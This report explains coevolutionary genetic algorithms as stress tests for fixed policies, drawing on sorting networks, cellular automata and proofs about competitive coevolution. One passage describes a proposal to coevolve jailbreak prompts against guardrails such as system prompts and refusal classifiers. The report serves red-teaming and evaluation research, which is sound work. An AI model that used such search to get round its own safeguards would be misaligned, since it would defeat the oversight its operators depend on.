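# Coevolutionary genetic algorithms as stress tests for fixed policies: what they can and cannot reveal

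## How a coevolutionary stress test works

A genetic algorithm is a search procedure that loosely imitates natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, selects the better ones and varies them to produce new candidates. A coevolutionary genetic algorithm keeps two populations and scores the members of each by how well they do when paired with members of the other. The populations can cooperate, but this report concerns the competitive kind, in which one population consists of attacks and the other of defences.

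Researchers mostly use coevolutionary genetic algorithms to breed better defences or better game players. A stress test uses them more narrowly, to find out how badly an existing policy can fail. A policy is any rule that maps observations to actions, such as a program, a trained neural network, an auditor's checklist or a page of written instructions for an AI agent. It is fixed if it doesn't change during the search for attacks on it. Other defences still evolve during the search, but they serve only to shape the attacks. The tester is interested in what those attacks do to the fixed policy.

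### One population

Suppose the policy defends a computer network, and an attack is a sequence of ten steps, each chosen from eight actions such as scanning a machine, exploiting a service, or waiting. There are then 8^10 possible attacks, a little over a billion. A simulator that needs one second per attack would take 34 years to try them all.

A genetic algorithm tries a tiny share of the possible sequences. It starts with a population of, say, fifty random sequences, runs each one against the policy and records the damage as the sequence's fitness, the score that determines its chances of reproducing. The algorithm then picks parents, favouring fitter sequences, for example by drawing two at random and keeping the fitter one. It makes offspring from the parents through mutation, which replaces a step or two at random, and recombination, which joins, say, the first four steps of one parent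 to the last six of another. It then selects which of the old and new sequences go on to the next generation and repeats the process. Many versions always carry the best sequence over unchanged, so the top score never falls.

In *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey attacks and defences that others have evolved in this way. They stress that the loop needs only a score for each attempt, not access to the target's internals. This suits a tester who can run a policy but cannot inspect its internals, or whose policy is written in words and so has no gradient.

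Relying on scores alone is also the method's weakness, because the search can get stuck at a local optimum. Researchers picture candidates as points on a fitness landscape, where similar candidates lie close together and height represents fitness. A local optimum is the top of a hill that is lower than another hill elsewhere. Every small change to a candidate there lowers its score, so selection discards the change. A large population and large mutations make the whole search less likely to end at a local optimum, but they do not rule it out.

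### Two populations

Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, describe competitive coevolution as two evolutionary algorithms that run independently except at the step where they compute fitness. At that step an attack meets a defence, the simulator returns an outcome, and each algorithm turns the outcome into a score for its own side. Hillis used the same coupling in 1990 to evolve sorting networks against lists that they failed to sort. In pseudocode, with L(d, a) for the damage that attack a does to defence d:

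```
attacks  = N random attacks
defences = N random defences
repeat for T generations:
    for every attack a and every defence d:
        run a against d and record the damage L(d, a)
    fitness of a = average damage over all defences
    fitness of d = minus the average damage over all attacks
    put the fittest attack in store
    attacks  = select and vary(attacks)
    defences = select and vary(defences)
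for every attack a in store:
    run a against the fixed policy P and record L(P, a)
report the attack with the largest L(P, a)
```

The last three lines are the replay, where the tester runs the fixed policy against attacks that evolved against other defenders. The lines before them are ordinary coevolution. Some versions alternate between the two sides, keeping one population unchanged for a few generations while the other evolves.

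Matching each of fifty attacks with each of fifty defences takes 2,500 matches per generation, whereas testing those attacks against a single policy takes fifty. In *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security*, O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues (2020) compare this with the scheme that needs the fewest matches, in which each candidate meets one opponent and its score depends heavily on which opponent it drew. They also list alternatives to the average for combining many outcomes into one score, including the maximum and the minimum. The choice affects which attacks survive, because scoring by the maximum rewards an attack that ruins one defence and fails against the other forty-nine, while scoring by the minimum rewards an attack that does at least some harm to all of them.

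However the algorithm combines the outcomes, the resulting fitness is relative, so an attack's score can rise because the attack improved or because the defences got worse. The handbook chapter *Coevolutionary Principles* traces much of the field's difficulty to this lack of an explicit measure of quality. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, describe what can go wrong. In cycling, the populations return to earlier strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, so each generation beats the one before it without lasting progress. In disengagement, one side wins every contest, so all members of the same population have the same score and selection has no basis for choosing among them. A population can also overspecialise, becoming good against the opponents it meets but brittle against others.

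The oldest remedy for lost progress is to keep an archive of past opponents and score new candidates against them too. In the simplest form, the hall of fame, each generation adds its best member, so the archive and the computation needed to use it grow indefinitely unless someone prunes it. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) describes populations that improve against the opponents they train on but get worse against validation opponents. Even with an archive, careful experimenters therefore test the finished candidates against held-out opponents that the search never uses.

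Cycling is less of a problem for a stress test than for coevolution in general, because a stress test has a measure of success, the damage to P. Cycling among the sparring partners wastes matches, but it doesn't harm the result as long as the store holds some attack that hurts P badly.

### Three tests from the same machinery

Small changes to the pseudocode produce different tests, and it is easy to report one test's result as another's.

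In one-sided search, the tester replaces the population of defences with the fixed policy P and uses damage to P as the fitness of an attack. The attacks don't need to be replayed against P afterwards, because every evaluation already took place on P. Hemberg and colleagues use runs in which only one side evolves as the baseline for their coevolutionary runs.

Coevolution with replay is the procedure described above. The defences may begin as random candidates or as variants of P, but P stays outside the loop, and damage to P does not affect which attacks reproduce. Most of the computing goes into matches against other defenders.

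The remaining design, usually called hardening, puts P into the population of defences and lets it evolve. Raj and Deb (2026) propose it for language models in *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, a position paper without experiments. One population would consist of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what it should refuse, and the other of guardrails such as system prompts, classifiers and refusal rules. The two would take turns evolving, and every jailbreak would be tested against every guardrail. They argue that ordinary testing, which uses a fixed set of attacks on a fixed model, finds real weaknesses but describes the two sides at only one moment.

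Someone who wants a defence that lasts has good reason to let both sides evolve. But a network operator who will run the same policy, P, for the next six months wants to know how P itself performs. After forty generations of hardening, the population may contain no copy of P. The surviving attacks are the ones that trouble P's descendants, which may have lost a weakness that P still has or gained one that P never had. If the descendants withstand the attacks, the operator has learned that a better policy exists but very little about the current one. Keeping a copy of P and replaying the attacks on it would test P directly, and takes only a few extra runs.

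### Worst-case loss

The quantity that a stress test tries to find is the worst-case loss:

W(p) = max over a in A of L(p, a)

Here p is a policy, A is the set of attacks the tester has decided to model, and L(p, a) is the damage that attack a does to p. In the network example, A contains the billion or so ten-step sequences, and W(P) is the damage done by the worst of them. If an attack's outcome varies from run to run, L is the average damage.

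Only an exhaustive search can be relied on to give W(P). Any other search gives a lower bound, because every attack a that it finds belongs to A, and W(P) is the maximum of L(P, a) over A, so L(P, a) ≤ W(P). If the search finds an attack that does 5 units of damage, the worst case is at least 5. Finding a second attack that does 9 raises the bound to 9. Failing to find a worse attack leaves the bound unchanged and proves nothing about safety.

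The bound holds only if the tester has measured the damage accurately, and searches tend to overestimate it. Suppose a hundred attacks each have a true damage of 5, and a simulator's results scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 1. A search that runs each attack once and reports the highest result will report about 7.5 on average, because it picks the run with the largest upward error. The tester can correct this by running the chosen attack again many times and using only the new results.

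The bound can be far from the truth, as an example from image recognition shows. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used a stronger search to attack published defences against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to mislead a classifier. The accuracy of a defence named PixelDefend fell from 75 per cent under the earlier tests to less than 10, and that of another, the High-level Guided Denoiser, fell from 75 per cent to zero. The accuracy of a network trained on adversarial examples hardly moved from 47 per cent. The earlier results did not show which defence would hold up, and the one that did had the lowest accuracy of the three in those tests.

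In the same work, Uesato and colleagues describe a model that lost almost no accuracy to attacks developed on another model, although a direct attack could reduce its accuracy to zero. Replay can miss weaknesses in the same way. When a replayed attack fails, it may only mean that the sparring partners had different weaknesses from P. A successful replay is solid evidence, because the damage to P can be measured.

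W also depends on A. If the ten-step sequences leave out an attacker who phones an employee and asks for a password, even the exact value of W(P) contains no information about that attack. Adding attacks to A can raise the maximum but never lower it. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives an extreme case, a classifier with a measured risk of 0, the best possible, and a true risk of 1, the worst possible. The modelled set was a proper subset of the real one, and the harmful inputs lay in the part that the test left out. More computing or a coevolutionary search would not fix this, because the search would still draw its attacks from A.

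### Why a moving defender might help

If the policy P is fixed, the most damaging attack in A stays the same however the sparring partners evolve. Each match against a partner also leaves one fewer for testing P. It is therefore far from obvious why a search for P's weak points should involve attacking the partners.

The usual answer is that coevolution helps the search escape local optima. According to *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015), the presumption is that an arms race reduces stagnation because the fitness landscape keeps changing. A small example shows how that can work and how it can fail. Six attacks lie in a row, so each has one or two neighbours. They do the following damage to the fixed policy P and to two other defenders, Q and R.

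| Defender | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Attack 5 | Attack 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The search looks at the neighbours of its current attack, moves to the better one if that is an improvement, and stops otherwise. This is a genetic algorithm with a population of one and the smallest possible mutation. A full genetic algorithm might jump past weaker attacks by luck. Starting from attack 1 against P, the search moves to attack 2, which does damage 5. The neighbours of attack 2 do damage 2 and 3, so the search stops there and misses W(P), which is 9.

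If the defender can also change, defences that repeatedly meet attack 2 come under pressure to block it. Suppose this produces Q, which completely blocks attacks 1 and 2. Attack 2 now does no damage and attack 3 does a little, so the search moves on through attacks 4 and 5 to attack 6. Replayed on P, attack 6 does damage 9. The search found this real weak point because Q removed the local peak where it had settled and left damage rising steadily towards attack 6.

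R differs from Q only in that it also blocks attack 6. The search again moves away from attack 2 and climbs the same slope, but it stops at attack 5 because attack 6 now scores 0. Attack 5 does 4 damage when replayed on P, which is less than the 5 that the plain search found.

Nothing in the algorithm steers it towards Q rather than R. Until an attacker reaches attack 6, the two defenders earn identical scores because they agree on the first five attacks. After that, selection favours R, the better defender, whose worst-case loss is 4 compared with 9 for Q. Hard selection among defenders can therefore close off the only route to P's worst weakness.

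A careful tester can limit the harm by keeping old attacks and resuming the search. If attack 2 is still in store, the result is 5 instead of 4. If the tester resumes the search on P from attack 5, instead of stopping there as a plain replay would, the next step leads to attack 6 and the full 9. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) reports a real episode of this sort, in which the searcher was a simulated two-legged walker and its opponent was the terrain. On flat ground the walker had settled into a kneeling shuffle. The system moved a copy of it to terrain with small stumps, where it eventually learned to stand up and jump, and then moved that version back to flat ground. After further training there, it scored 349, against 309 for the kneeling gait given the same amount of computation. In a control run without the detour, 3,000 more iterations on flat ground brought no substantial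 change. This is a single episode that the experimenters picked because it was interesting, but the mechanism is plainly the one in the table.

### The baseline to beat

Restarting the search from a different attack is a much simpler way to escape a local optimum, and it doesn't require Q, R or replay. In the example, searches against P that start at attacks 1, 2 or 3 all end at attack 2, with damage 5, while those that start at 4, 5 or 6 all end at attack 6, with damage 9. A single random start therefore finds the worst case half the time. Two random starts find it three times in four, and four find it fifteen times in sixteen.

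Coevolution therefore has to beat one-sided search with random restarts, not just a single one-sided search that got stuck. It also has to do so on a matched budget, which means that each method gets the same number of evaluations. Even in the toy case, the route through Q takes ten evaluations (three on P, six on Q and one replay), when six would have covered every possible attack. With fifty attacks and fifty defences, as above, one-sided search can run for fifty generations on the evaluations that coevolution uses in one. Dong and colleagues describe two fair ways to compare searches. One fixes the budget and compares how good a result each method reaches, and the other fixes the result and compares how much of the budget each method uses to reach it.

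MAP-Elites, an evolutionary search that keeps the best candidate of each behavioural type, is another alternative that leaves the defender unchanged. It divides the space of behaviours into cells and admits a new candidate if its cell is empty or if it beats the current occupant (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026, *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*). A weak attack of an unusual kind can therefore survive, since it competes only with attacks of the same kind, and may later lead to a strong one.

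The most direct evidence on how often a changing target helps in practice comes from biology. In *The variability of evolvability*, Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025) evolved simulated gene networks to produce a target pattern. Some populations had the same target throughout, while others had a target that switched back and forth between two patterns. Over 105 pairs of patterns, switching had no general effect on the highest fitness that the populations reached. It raised the peak for some pairs and lowered it for others. Much depended on where a population was on the new fitness landscape when the target switched. In one case it was on a slope and climbed, while in another it was on a wide plateau where most mutations made no difference. The paper describes evolution towards one target as having "deceived" such populations about the other, as R does to the attackers in the table.

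The study also tested a cruder disturbance on fifteen of the landscapes. Whenever the target would have switched, it was kept fixed and the whole population was given a burst of random mutations instead. In thirteen of the fifteen, fitness rose further than in the undisturbed runs. This is not quite a random restart, and the study's targets switched on a schedule, whereas a coevolving defender would respond to the population. Still, the result suggests that random mutation is the more dependable way to escape a local optimum, and that the case for coevolution depends on problems where the defender's reaction carries some information.

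Gupta, Zaman and colleagues (2022) describe one such problem in *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes*. They studied a virus that enters the bacterium *E. coli* through one protein on its surface and sometimes evolves the ability to use another. In the population they reconstructed, the first mutation toward that ability helped the virus only on the original host, and the second helped only on a host that had since become resistant. Selection on either host alone would not have favored both mutations. When they reran the evolution, the virus gained the new ability in three of twelve populations that began with the original host and in none of twelve that began with the resistant one. The reruns alone are weak evidence, because even if the starting host made no difference, all three successes would occur in populations that began with the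 original host about one time in nine. The measurements of the separate mutations are stronger evidence, and they also suggest that an opponent that is too strong too early is of little use.

### Two meanings of "stronger"

Another result of the virus experiment is relevant to stress tests. The final virus, which had five mutations and the new way of entering the host, outcompeted the two-mutation version on resistant hosts but had no such advantage on the original host. Coevolution had produced something new, but whether it made the virus stronger depends on the host.

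The same ambiguity affects nearly all claims that coevolution finds "stronger" attacks. "Stronger" can mean that an attack does more damage to the policy being tested, or that it works against more policies. In the table, attack 6 does 9 damage to P, 9 to Q and none to R, while attack 5 does 4 to each. The owner of P should worry about attack 6 and can rank attack 5 below even attack 2. Someone who does not know which defender an attacker will face might well choose attack 5, the only one of the six that does at least 4 damage to all three.

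Anne and colleagues split the second meaning further, with separate measures for whether a solution beats most opponents, whether it beats strong ones, and whether it has any weakness, which they take to be its worst result against any opponent. The measures can disagree sharply. In their version of Pong, the best controllers won between 54 and 64 per cent of their matches, depending on the method and the side of the court. Yet every method scored 0.00 on the weakness measure, because even the most solid controllers met some opponent that took all the points. All of these measures describe results against a pool of opponents. Anne and colleagues object that a search which fixes one side reveals only the part of the problem that the experimenter picked. In a stress test that part is P, and damage to P is a single cell in the table of results.

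The fitness score in each kind of search corresponds to one of the two meanings. One-sided search selects for damage to P, while coevolution, when it averages over the current defences, selects for breadth across opponents that change each generation. Testing both sets of attacks against a varied pool therefore tends to favour coevolution, and testing them only on P tends to favour one-sided search. To find out whether coevolution exposes more of P's weak points, the tester has to replay its attacks on P and compare the results with what one-sided search with restarts finds there in the same number of evaluations. To find out whether coevolution's attacks work more widely, the tester has to run both sets against opponents held out from both searches.

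## Sorting networks and evolving test cases

Hillis (1990) ran the experiment that first drew wide attention to competitive coevolution. *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure* describes how he evolved sorting networks against random test cases, then let the test cases evolve too, and got smaller networks the second time.

### Sixteen inputs

A sorting network puts numbers in order using a fixed list of exchanges. Each exchange compares the numbers at two given positions and swaps them if the larger one comes first. The positions are the same for every input. In the terms of the previous section, the network is a policy and an input is an attack, which succeeds if the output is out of order.

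Sorting four numbers takes five exchanges. Dobbelaere's *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs* lists a network that compares positions 1 and 3, then 2 and 4, then 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, and finally 2 and 3. Given 3, 1, 4, 2, the first two exchanges change nothing. The third produces 1, 3, 4, 2, the fourth produces 1, 3, 2, 4, and the fifth produces 1, 2, 3, 4.

Sixteen different numbers can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, but a complete test of a sixteen-input sorting network needs only 65,536 inputs, the 2^16 strings of sixteen zeros and ones. By a theorem called the zero-one principle, a network that fails on any input also fails on at least one of these strings. If a network puts a larger number ahead of a smaller number b, we can replace every number in the input greater than b with 1 and all the others with 0. This replacement never reverses the order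 of two numbers, although it can make them equal, so after every exchange the ones are where the numbers greater than b would have been. A 1 therefore comes out ahead of a 0, and the network fails on this string too.

The four-number network shows this on a small scale. Without its last exchange, it turns 3, 1, 4, 2 into 1, 3, 2, 4, with the 3 ahead of the 2. Replacing each number above 2 with 1 and the others with 0 gives the input 1010, which the shortened network turns into 0101. The shortened network fails on 1010 and 0101 and sorts the other fourteen strings. A test on ten random strings would miss both failures about a quarter of the time.

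Hillis chose sixteen inputs because the problem had a history of surprises. In 1962 Bose and Nelson published a method that needed 65 exchanges and conjectured that nobody could do better. Others reduced the number to 63 in 1964 and 62 in 1969, and Green found a network with 60 later in 1969.

Green's 60-exchange network is still the smallest known for sorting sixteen numbers. Dobbelaere's table, last updated in April 2025, lists it as the record and gives a proven lower bound of 57, so a network with 57, 58 or 59 exchanges may still exist. According to *Optimal sorting networks*, an open-problem page last checked in August 2026, mathematicians have proved the minimum size only for networks of up to twelve inputs.

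### Random tests, then parasites

Hillis placed 65,536 networks on a grid whose edges wrapped round, and each network bred with others nearby. Every network carried two copies of its genes, each with room for 60 exchanges. The network had one exchange where the copies agreed and both where they differed, so it could have from 60 to 120 exchanges. This let the search pass through longer networks on the way to short ones.

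Hillis also gave the search a considerable head start. Most of the smallest known networks for sixteen inputs begin with the same 32 exchanges, so he put these into every network and filled in the rest at random. Those 32 exchanges reduce the 65,536 zero-one strings to 168 different patterns, 17 of which are already in order. Similarly, the first four exchanges of the four-number network leave six patterns, of which only 0101 is out of order.

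In the first version of the experiment, a network's fitness was the share of randomly sampled tests it sorted, and the better half of each generation reproduced. Runs lasted up to 5,000 generations. Typically one good network, or a few equally good ones, appeared fairly early and spread until their descendants filled the grid or divided it into territories. Progress then usually stopped. The best network had 65 exchanges, no better than Bose and Nelson's.

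In the second version, each place on the grid also held what Hillis called a parasite, a group of 10 to 20 test cases. The parasite's fitness was the number of its tests that the network in the same place failed, and the network's fitness depended on how many it passed. The parasites, like the networks, evolved by selection, mutation and recombination. The best network now had 61 exchanges, one more than Green's.

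Hillis's result is weaker evidence for coevolution in general than its fame suggests. Hillis compares the best network from each method and does not report how many runs each one had. The methods also did not have matched budgets. Some of the coevolving runs lasted tens of thousands of generations, though each generation took less computing. Hillis also tried changing the tests over time and across the grid without evolving them, but gives no results for either. That comparison would have been useful because, in the gene networks of Petak and colleagues, a burst of random mutations often worked in place of a changing target. Hillis does say that the runs with parasites were consistently better and faster than those without.

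### Two reasons for the gain

Hillis's first explanation is that parasites help the population escape local optima. If a flawed design becomes common, a parasite whose tests expose the flaw scores well in many places and multiplies. The design may have been the best available while it was rare, but its fitness now falls, which gives other designs a chance to spread. Runs with fixed criteria tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, and Hillis saw no such tendency in the runs with parasites.

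The other explanation is that coevolution wastes fewer tests. After the first few generations, nearly every viable network could sort most of the random tests, so the results did little to show which networks were better. A parasite gains no fitness from a test that every network passes, so selection removes such tests. The remaining tests are informative enough that 10 or 20 per network suffice. Running all 65,536 zero-one strings through every network would have taken 4.3 billion runs per generation, whereas 20 tests per network take 1.3 million.

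### What carries over to a fixed policy

Hillis measured improvement in the sorting networks, and used the parasites (the evolving test cases) to produce a smaller network. He did not test the parasites on a network from outside the run, or compare them with tests found by attacking one network directly. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that coevolution finds stronger attacks on a fixed policy.

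The saving on tests does not apply to stress-testing a fixed policy. A sorting network has to sort every input, so estimating its quality takes many tests, and choosing them well reduces the number needed. Measuring what one attack does to one fixed policy takes a single run, or a few if the outcome varies, so there are no wasted tests to remove.

The argument about local optima could also apply with the roles reversed. For that to happen, defenders that withstand the most common attack would have to make it unprofitable and so push the attackers towards a different one, as defender Q did in the six-attack example. Hillis's grid put pressure on both the networks and the test cases, but the paper describes the effect only on the networks.

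### Tests that are too hard

A test that every network fails is as uninformative as one that every network passes. If all the parasites become this hard, the two populations disengage. *Learning lessons from the common cold*, by Cartlidge and Bullock, describes a simple game designed to produce disengagement. Each of 25 hosts was a string of 100 zeros and ones, and the player with more ones won. Each of 25 parasites had two such strings and scored a one at any position where either string had a one, which gave it an advantage. Without selection, mutation would leave the hosts with ones in about 50 positions and the parasites in about 75.

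When parasites gained fitness for every win, both populations improved quickly at first, but then the parasites began to win every contest. Between about generation 75 and generation 450, neither population was under selection, and both drifted back to the levels that mutation alone would produce.

Cartlidge and Bullock countered disengagement by reducing the parasites' virulence. They took the idea from the common cold, which spreads better when its host stays active. In their scheme, a parasite earns the highest fitness when its opponents win a quarter of their contests, and it loses fitness if they win more or fewer. The populations then stayed engaged, and both sides reached higher levels than before. When the parasites had three strings instead of two, the populations disengaged immediately and permanently under the ordinary scoring but stayed engaged in every run with reduced virulence.

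Cartlidge and Bullock also tested reduced virulence on sorting networks with 13 inputs and 45 exchanges, using parasites of 40 lists each. Over 30 runs per condition, with equal computing time, reduced virulence helped most with populations of 25 and less with populations of 50 and 100. Disengagement would explain this pattern, because a large population is less likely to lose every contest. But they did not measure disengagement directly in these runs, and they call the results suggestive rather than conclusive.

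In a later thesis, *Rules of Engagement* (2004), Cartlidge added a baseline of random tests. When networks faced parasites from anywhere in the population, ordinary coevolution did no better than random tests until the population reached 100. On a grid, where the same lineages keep facing each other, reduced virulence beat both at every population size from 25 to 225. Hillis's grid was almost 300 times the size of the largest of these, so these results can't show whether disengagement held back his runs.

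The thesis also describes a version of the counting game in which coevolution does worse than ordinary evolution. Hosts that faced random parasites held about 60 ones out of 100. A few of those parasites were always close enough to the hosts in ability for selection to favor better hosts, so selection was weak but steady. Coevolving hosts that became disengaged from their parasites went long periods without selection and fell to about 50.

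Making the parasites milder reduces performance, however, when contests still distinguish between candidates. Cartlidge measured this effect by replacing the hosts with an exact copy of the parasites in every generation, which guaranteed engagement. After 600 generations, average performance was 99.1 per cent of the maximum with full virulence, 94.8 per cent with moderate virulence and 75.1 per cent with the mildest setting.

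Reduced virulence creates a further problem for a stress test because it gives a low score to an attack that defeats every sparring partner, even though that attack is an obvious one to try on the fixed policy. The pseudocode in the previous section stores the fittest attack of each generation, so it would not store this one. A tester who uses reduced virulence should therefore choose which attacks to store by the damage they do and use the moderated score only for breeding. Ties are less common when damage has many possible values instead of just pass and fail, so there may be less need for reduced virulence in those cases.

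### Replaying tests on fixed automata

Pagie and Mitchell, in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, come closer to a stress test, although they too were looking for better defenders. Their defenders were cellular automata, in this case rings of 149 cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its three nearest neighbours on each side. Within 320 steps, every cell must hold the value that most cells held at the start. No such rule can achieve this for every starting arrangement on rings of every size.

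The rules that evolve fall into three types. The crudest type gives the same answer for every string. A block-expanding rule has a default answer, but switches if the string contains a long enough run of the other value, which then spreads round the ring. These rules are right on 55 to 72 per cent of random strings. The best rules, called particle rules, make larger patterns travel along the ring and interact, and are right on at least 72 per cent.

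Pagie and Mitchell ran ordinary evolution and coevolution 100 times each. Unlike Hillis, they gave both methods the same budget, with 900 automata on a grid and about 40 million classifications per run. Coevolution found a particle rule in 86 of its 100 runs, while ordinary evolution, which used new random strings in every generation, found one in 2.

Pagie and Mitchell traced much of the difference to what they call deceptive blocks. While block-expanding rules were common, the evolving strings acquired long runs of the minority value, which led those rules to classify it as the majority. This is an observed case of Hillis's first explanation. To test it, they let only the proportion of ones in each string evolve and arranged the values at random, so that no deceptive pattern could persist. Particle rules then appeared in 23 runs. Adjusting the difficulty of the tests therefore helped, but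 most of the gain depended on tests that targeted a specific weakness.

In a test much like a replay, Pagie and Mitchell also took five particle rules from the last generation of one run and tested them, unchanged, on the strings from earlier generations. For comparison, they used random strings with the same proportions of ones. The strings that had evolved against block-expanding rules were easier for the five rules than the random strings were, but those from the later period, when particle rules had appeared in the population, were much harder.

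Attacks evolved against one kind of defender did worse than random attacks when used against another kind, while attacks evolved against relatives of the fixed rules exposed real weaknesses. This may suggest that test cases should be evolved against opponents that resemble the policy under test, but the evidence is a single run. The five rules also came from the same population that had shaped the strings, which gave the replay an unusually good chance of exposing weaknesses. Pagie and Mitchell did not search for strings against the five rules directly, so it is unclear whether one-sided search would have found more damaging ones for the same effort.

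The later strings deceived the five fixed rules even more than the automata in the population at the time. The figure for those automata is an average over the whole population, which still included rules that give the same answer to every string. No pattern can deceive such rules, so they lower the average. The difference therefore does not necessarily mean that the fixed rules had lost earlier defences.

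Coevolution's narrow tests also seem to have produced narrower automata. Among the runs that found particle rules, the best rule in each run scored 0.76 on average with fully evolving strings and 0.80 when only the proportion of ones evolved. Pagie and Mitchell suggest that the first group had adapted to the unusual strings it evolved against and so did worse on strings in general. Selection may account for part of the gap, since 86 runs succeeded with fully evolving strings and only 23 with the less effective method.

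### Checking every input

Pagie and Mitchell had to estimate performance from samples because there are 2^149 possible strings, or about 7 × 10^44. For a sorting network with sixteen inputs, a computer can test all 65,536 zero-one strings in milliseconds. If the network sorts them all, it sorts every other input too, by the zero-one principle. Its worst-case loss is then zero, and no search, coevolutionary or otherwise, can find an input it fails to sort.

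A stress test cannot guarantee that a network sorts every input, even with as many runs as an exhaustive test. Suppose a network fails on just one of the 65,536 strings. Testing every string is certain to find the failure, but 65,536 random draws would miss it 37 per cent of the time. A guided search may do much better than random draws, but it isn't certain to find the failure either.

Exhaustive checking works for larger networks than Hillis's. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes an AI research agent that tried to beat the record of 180 exchanges for 31 inputs but only matched it. A separate program, written by an agent that had not seen the original checker, confirmed that the network sorted all 2^31 zero-one strings, about 2.1 billion of them. Each additional input doubles the number of strings, so computing power limits exhaustive checking to networks not much larger than this.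 The method also depends on the zero-one principle, the theorem that lets a finite list stand for every possible input. No equivalent is known for an audit rule or a page of instructions for an AI agent.

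## A mathematical problem that coevolution solves and one-sided search does not

Hillis gave two reasons why evolving the test cases might help, but his experiments could not isolate either of them. Lehre and Lin (2024), in *Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution*, replaced his sorting networks with a problem simple enough for proofs. On this problem, the number of evaluations a coevolutionary algorithm needs grows polynomially with the problem's size, while a similar algorithm with one population almost certainly needs exponentially many.

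### The DIAGONAL problem

A design x and a test y are both strings of n zeros and ones. With |x| for the number of ones in x, the score is

DIAGONAL(x, y) = 1 if |y| ≤ |x|, and 0 otherwise.

A score of 1 means the design passes the test. Only the number of ones matters, so the strength of each design or test is a single number. The all-ones design passes every test and is the only design that passes the all-ones test.

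The goal is the pair in which both strings are all ones, and an ε-approximation is a pair with fewer than εn zeros in total. Lehre and Lin describe the goal as a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own string. The all-ones design is also in equilibrium with every other test, since no test can defeat it, but only the pair with the hardest test counts as the goal in the theorems.

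Their coevolutionary algorithm, the (1, λ)-CoEA, holds one design and one test and changes them in turn. On the design's turn, it makes λ copies of the design and flips each of a copy's n bits with probability χ/n, an average of χ flips per copy. It runs the copies against the current test, keeps one that passes and discards the parent. On the test's turn, it does the same with copies of the test and keeps one that the design fails. If all the copies score the same, it picks one at random.

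The one-population counterpart, the (1, λ)-EA, joins the design and the test into a single string of 2n bits. It makes λ mutated copies of the whole string and keeps one with the highest DIAGONAL score.

### Four bits by hand

Let n be 4, and suppose for simplicity that every copy differs from its parent in exactly one bit. Starting from all zeros, coevolution can go as follows.

| Turn | Side that changes | Design | Test | One-bit changes that win |
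|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test | 0000 | 1000 | 4 of 4 |
| 2 | Design | 0100 | 1000 | 4 of 4 |
| 3 | Test | 0100 | 1010 | 3 of 4 |
| 4 | Design | 0110 | 1010 | 3 of 4 |
| 5 | Test | 0110 | 1011 | 2 of 4 |
| 6 | Design | 0111 | 1011 | 2 of 4 |
| 7 | Test | 0111 | 1111 | 1 of 4 |
| 8 | Design | 1111 | 1111 | 1 of 4 |

On every turn, a change wins if and only if it adds a one. Every change does this on the first two turns, because the string has no ones to lose, but from turn 3 on some changes don't, and those fail. The score is still only pass or fail, but the opponent is now just strong enough to make it informative.

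Suppose the one-population algorithm starts from the pair reached after turn 6, 0111 and 1011. Four of the eight possible one-bit changes keep the score at 1. One of them completes the design, and the other three make the test easier. Coevolution completes the test on turn 7, but here that change lowers the score to 0, so selection rejects it. If the algorithm makes the test easier instead, the design has three ones and the test has two. All eight changes from there score 1, so selection favors none of them, and five of the eight lead away from the goal.

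### The two theorems

The negative theorem covers the one-population algorithm from a random start, with any constant χ in (0, 1] and any λ that grows no faster than some power of n. With probability 1 − e^(−Ω(n)), the algorithm needs at least e^(Ω(n)) evaluations to find an ε-approximation, for any ε between 0 and 1/4. Here Ω(n) is a quantity that grows at least in proportion to n.

The positive theorem requires a constant χ strictly between 0 and 1 and a large number of offspring:

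λ ≥ (264(2 − δ)n)^(4/(1 − χ))

Here δ, between 0 and 1, is the tolerated error. The coevolutionary algorithm starts with both strings all zeros and resets both to all zeros every 8(2 − δ)n generations. With these restarts, it finds a δ-approximation in at most 24(2 − δ)λn evaluations on average.

These conditions are far from practical. With n = 100, χ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the theorem requires about 4 × 10^37 offspring per generation, although there are only about 10^30 possible designs. The theorem shows how the required computation grows with n, but it is not a guide to choosing settings for a test. The all-zeros start is only partly a handicap, because it is as far as possible from the goal but matches the two sides perfectly.

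Lehre and Lin's experiments are more encouraging. They started the coevolutionary algorithm from a random initial state and used only as many offspring as there were bits, from 100 to 1,000. With χ = 0.6, the best of the mutation rates they tried, the average number of evaluations grew roughly in proportion to λn. Raising the mutation rate far enough made the algorithm inefficient.

### Why the proofs work

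Near the goal, both strings consist mostly of ones, so a random flip is more likely to change a one to a zero than the reverse. Selection in the one-population algorithm does not correct this, because a sizeable share of the offspring have the top score and the algorithm chooses among them at random. On average, the pair therefore moves away from the goal. The negative drift theorem gives a lower bound on the time needed to reach it, because covering a distance proportional to n against a steady drift requires a sequence of favourable steps whose probability shrinks exponentially with n.

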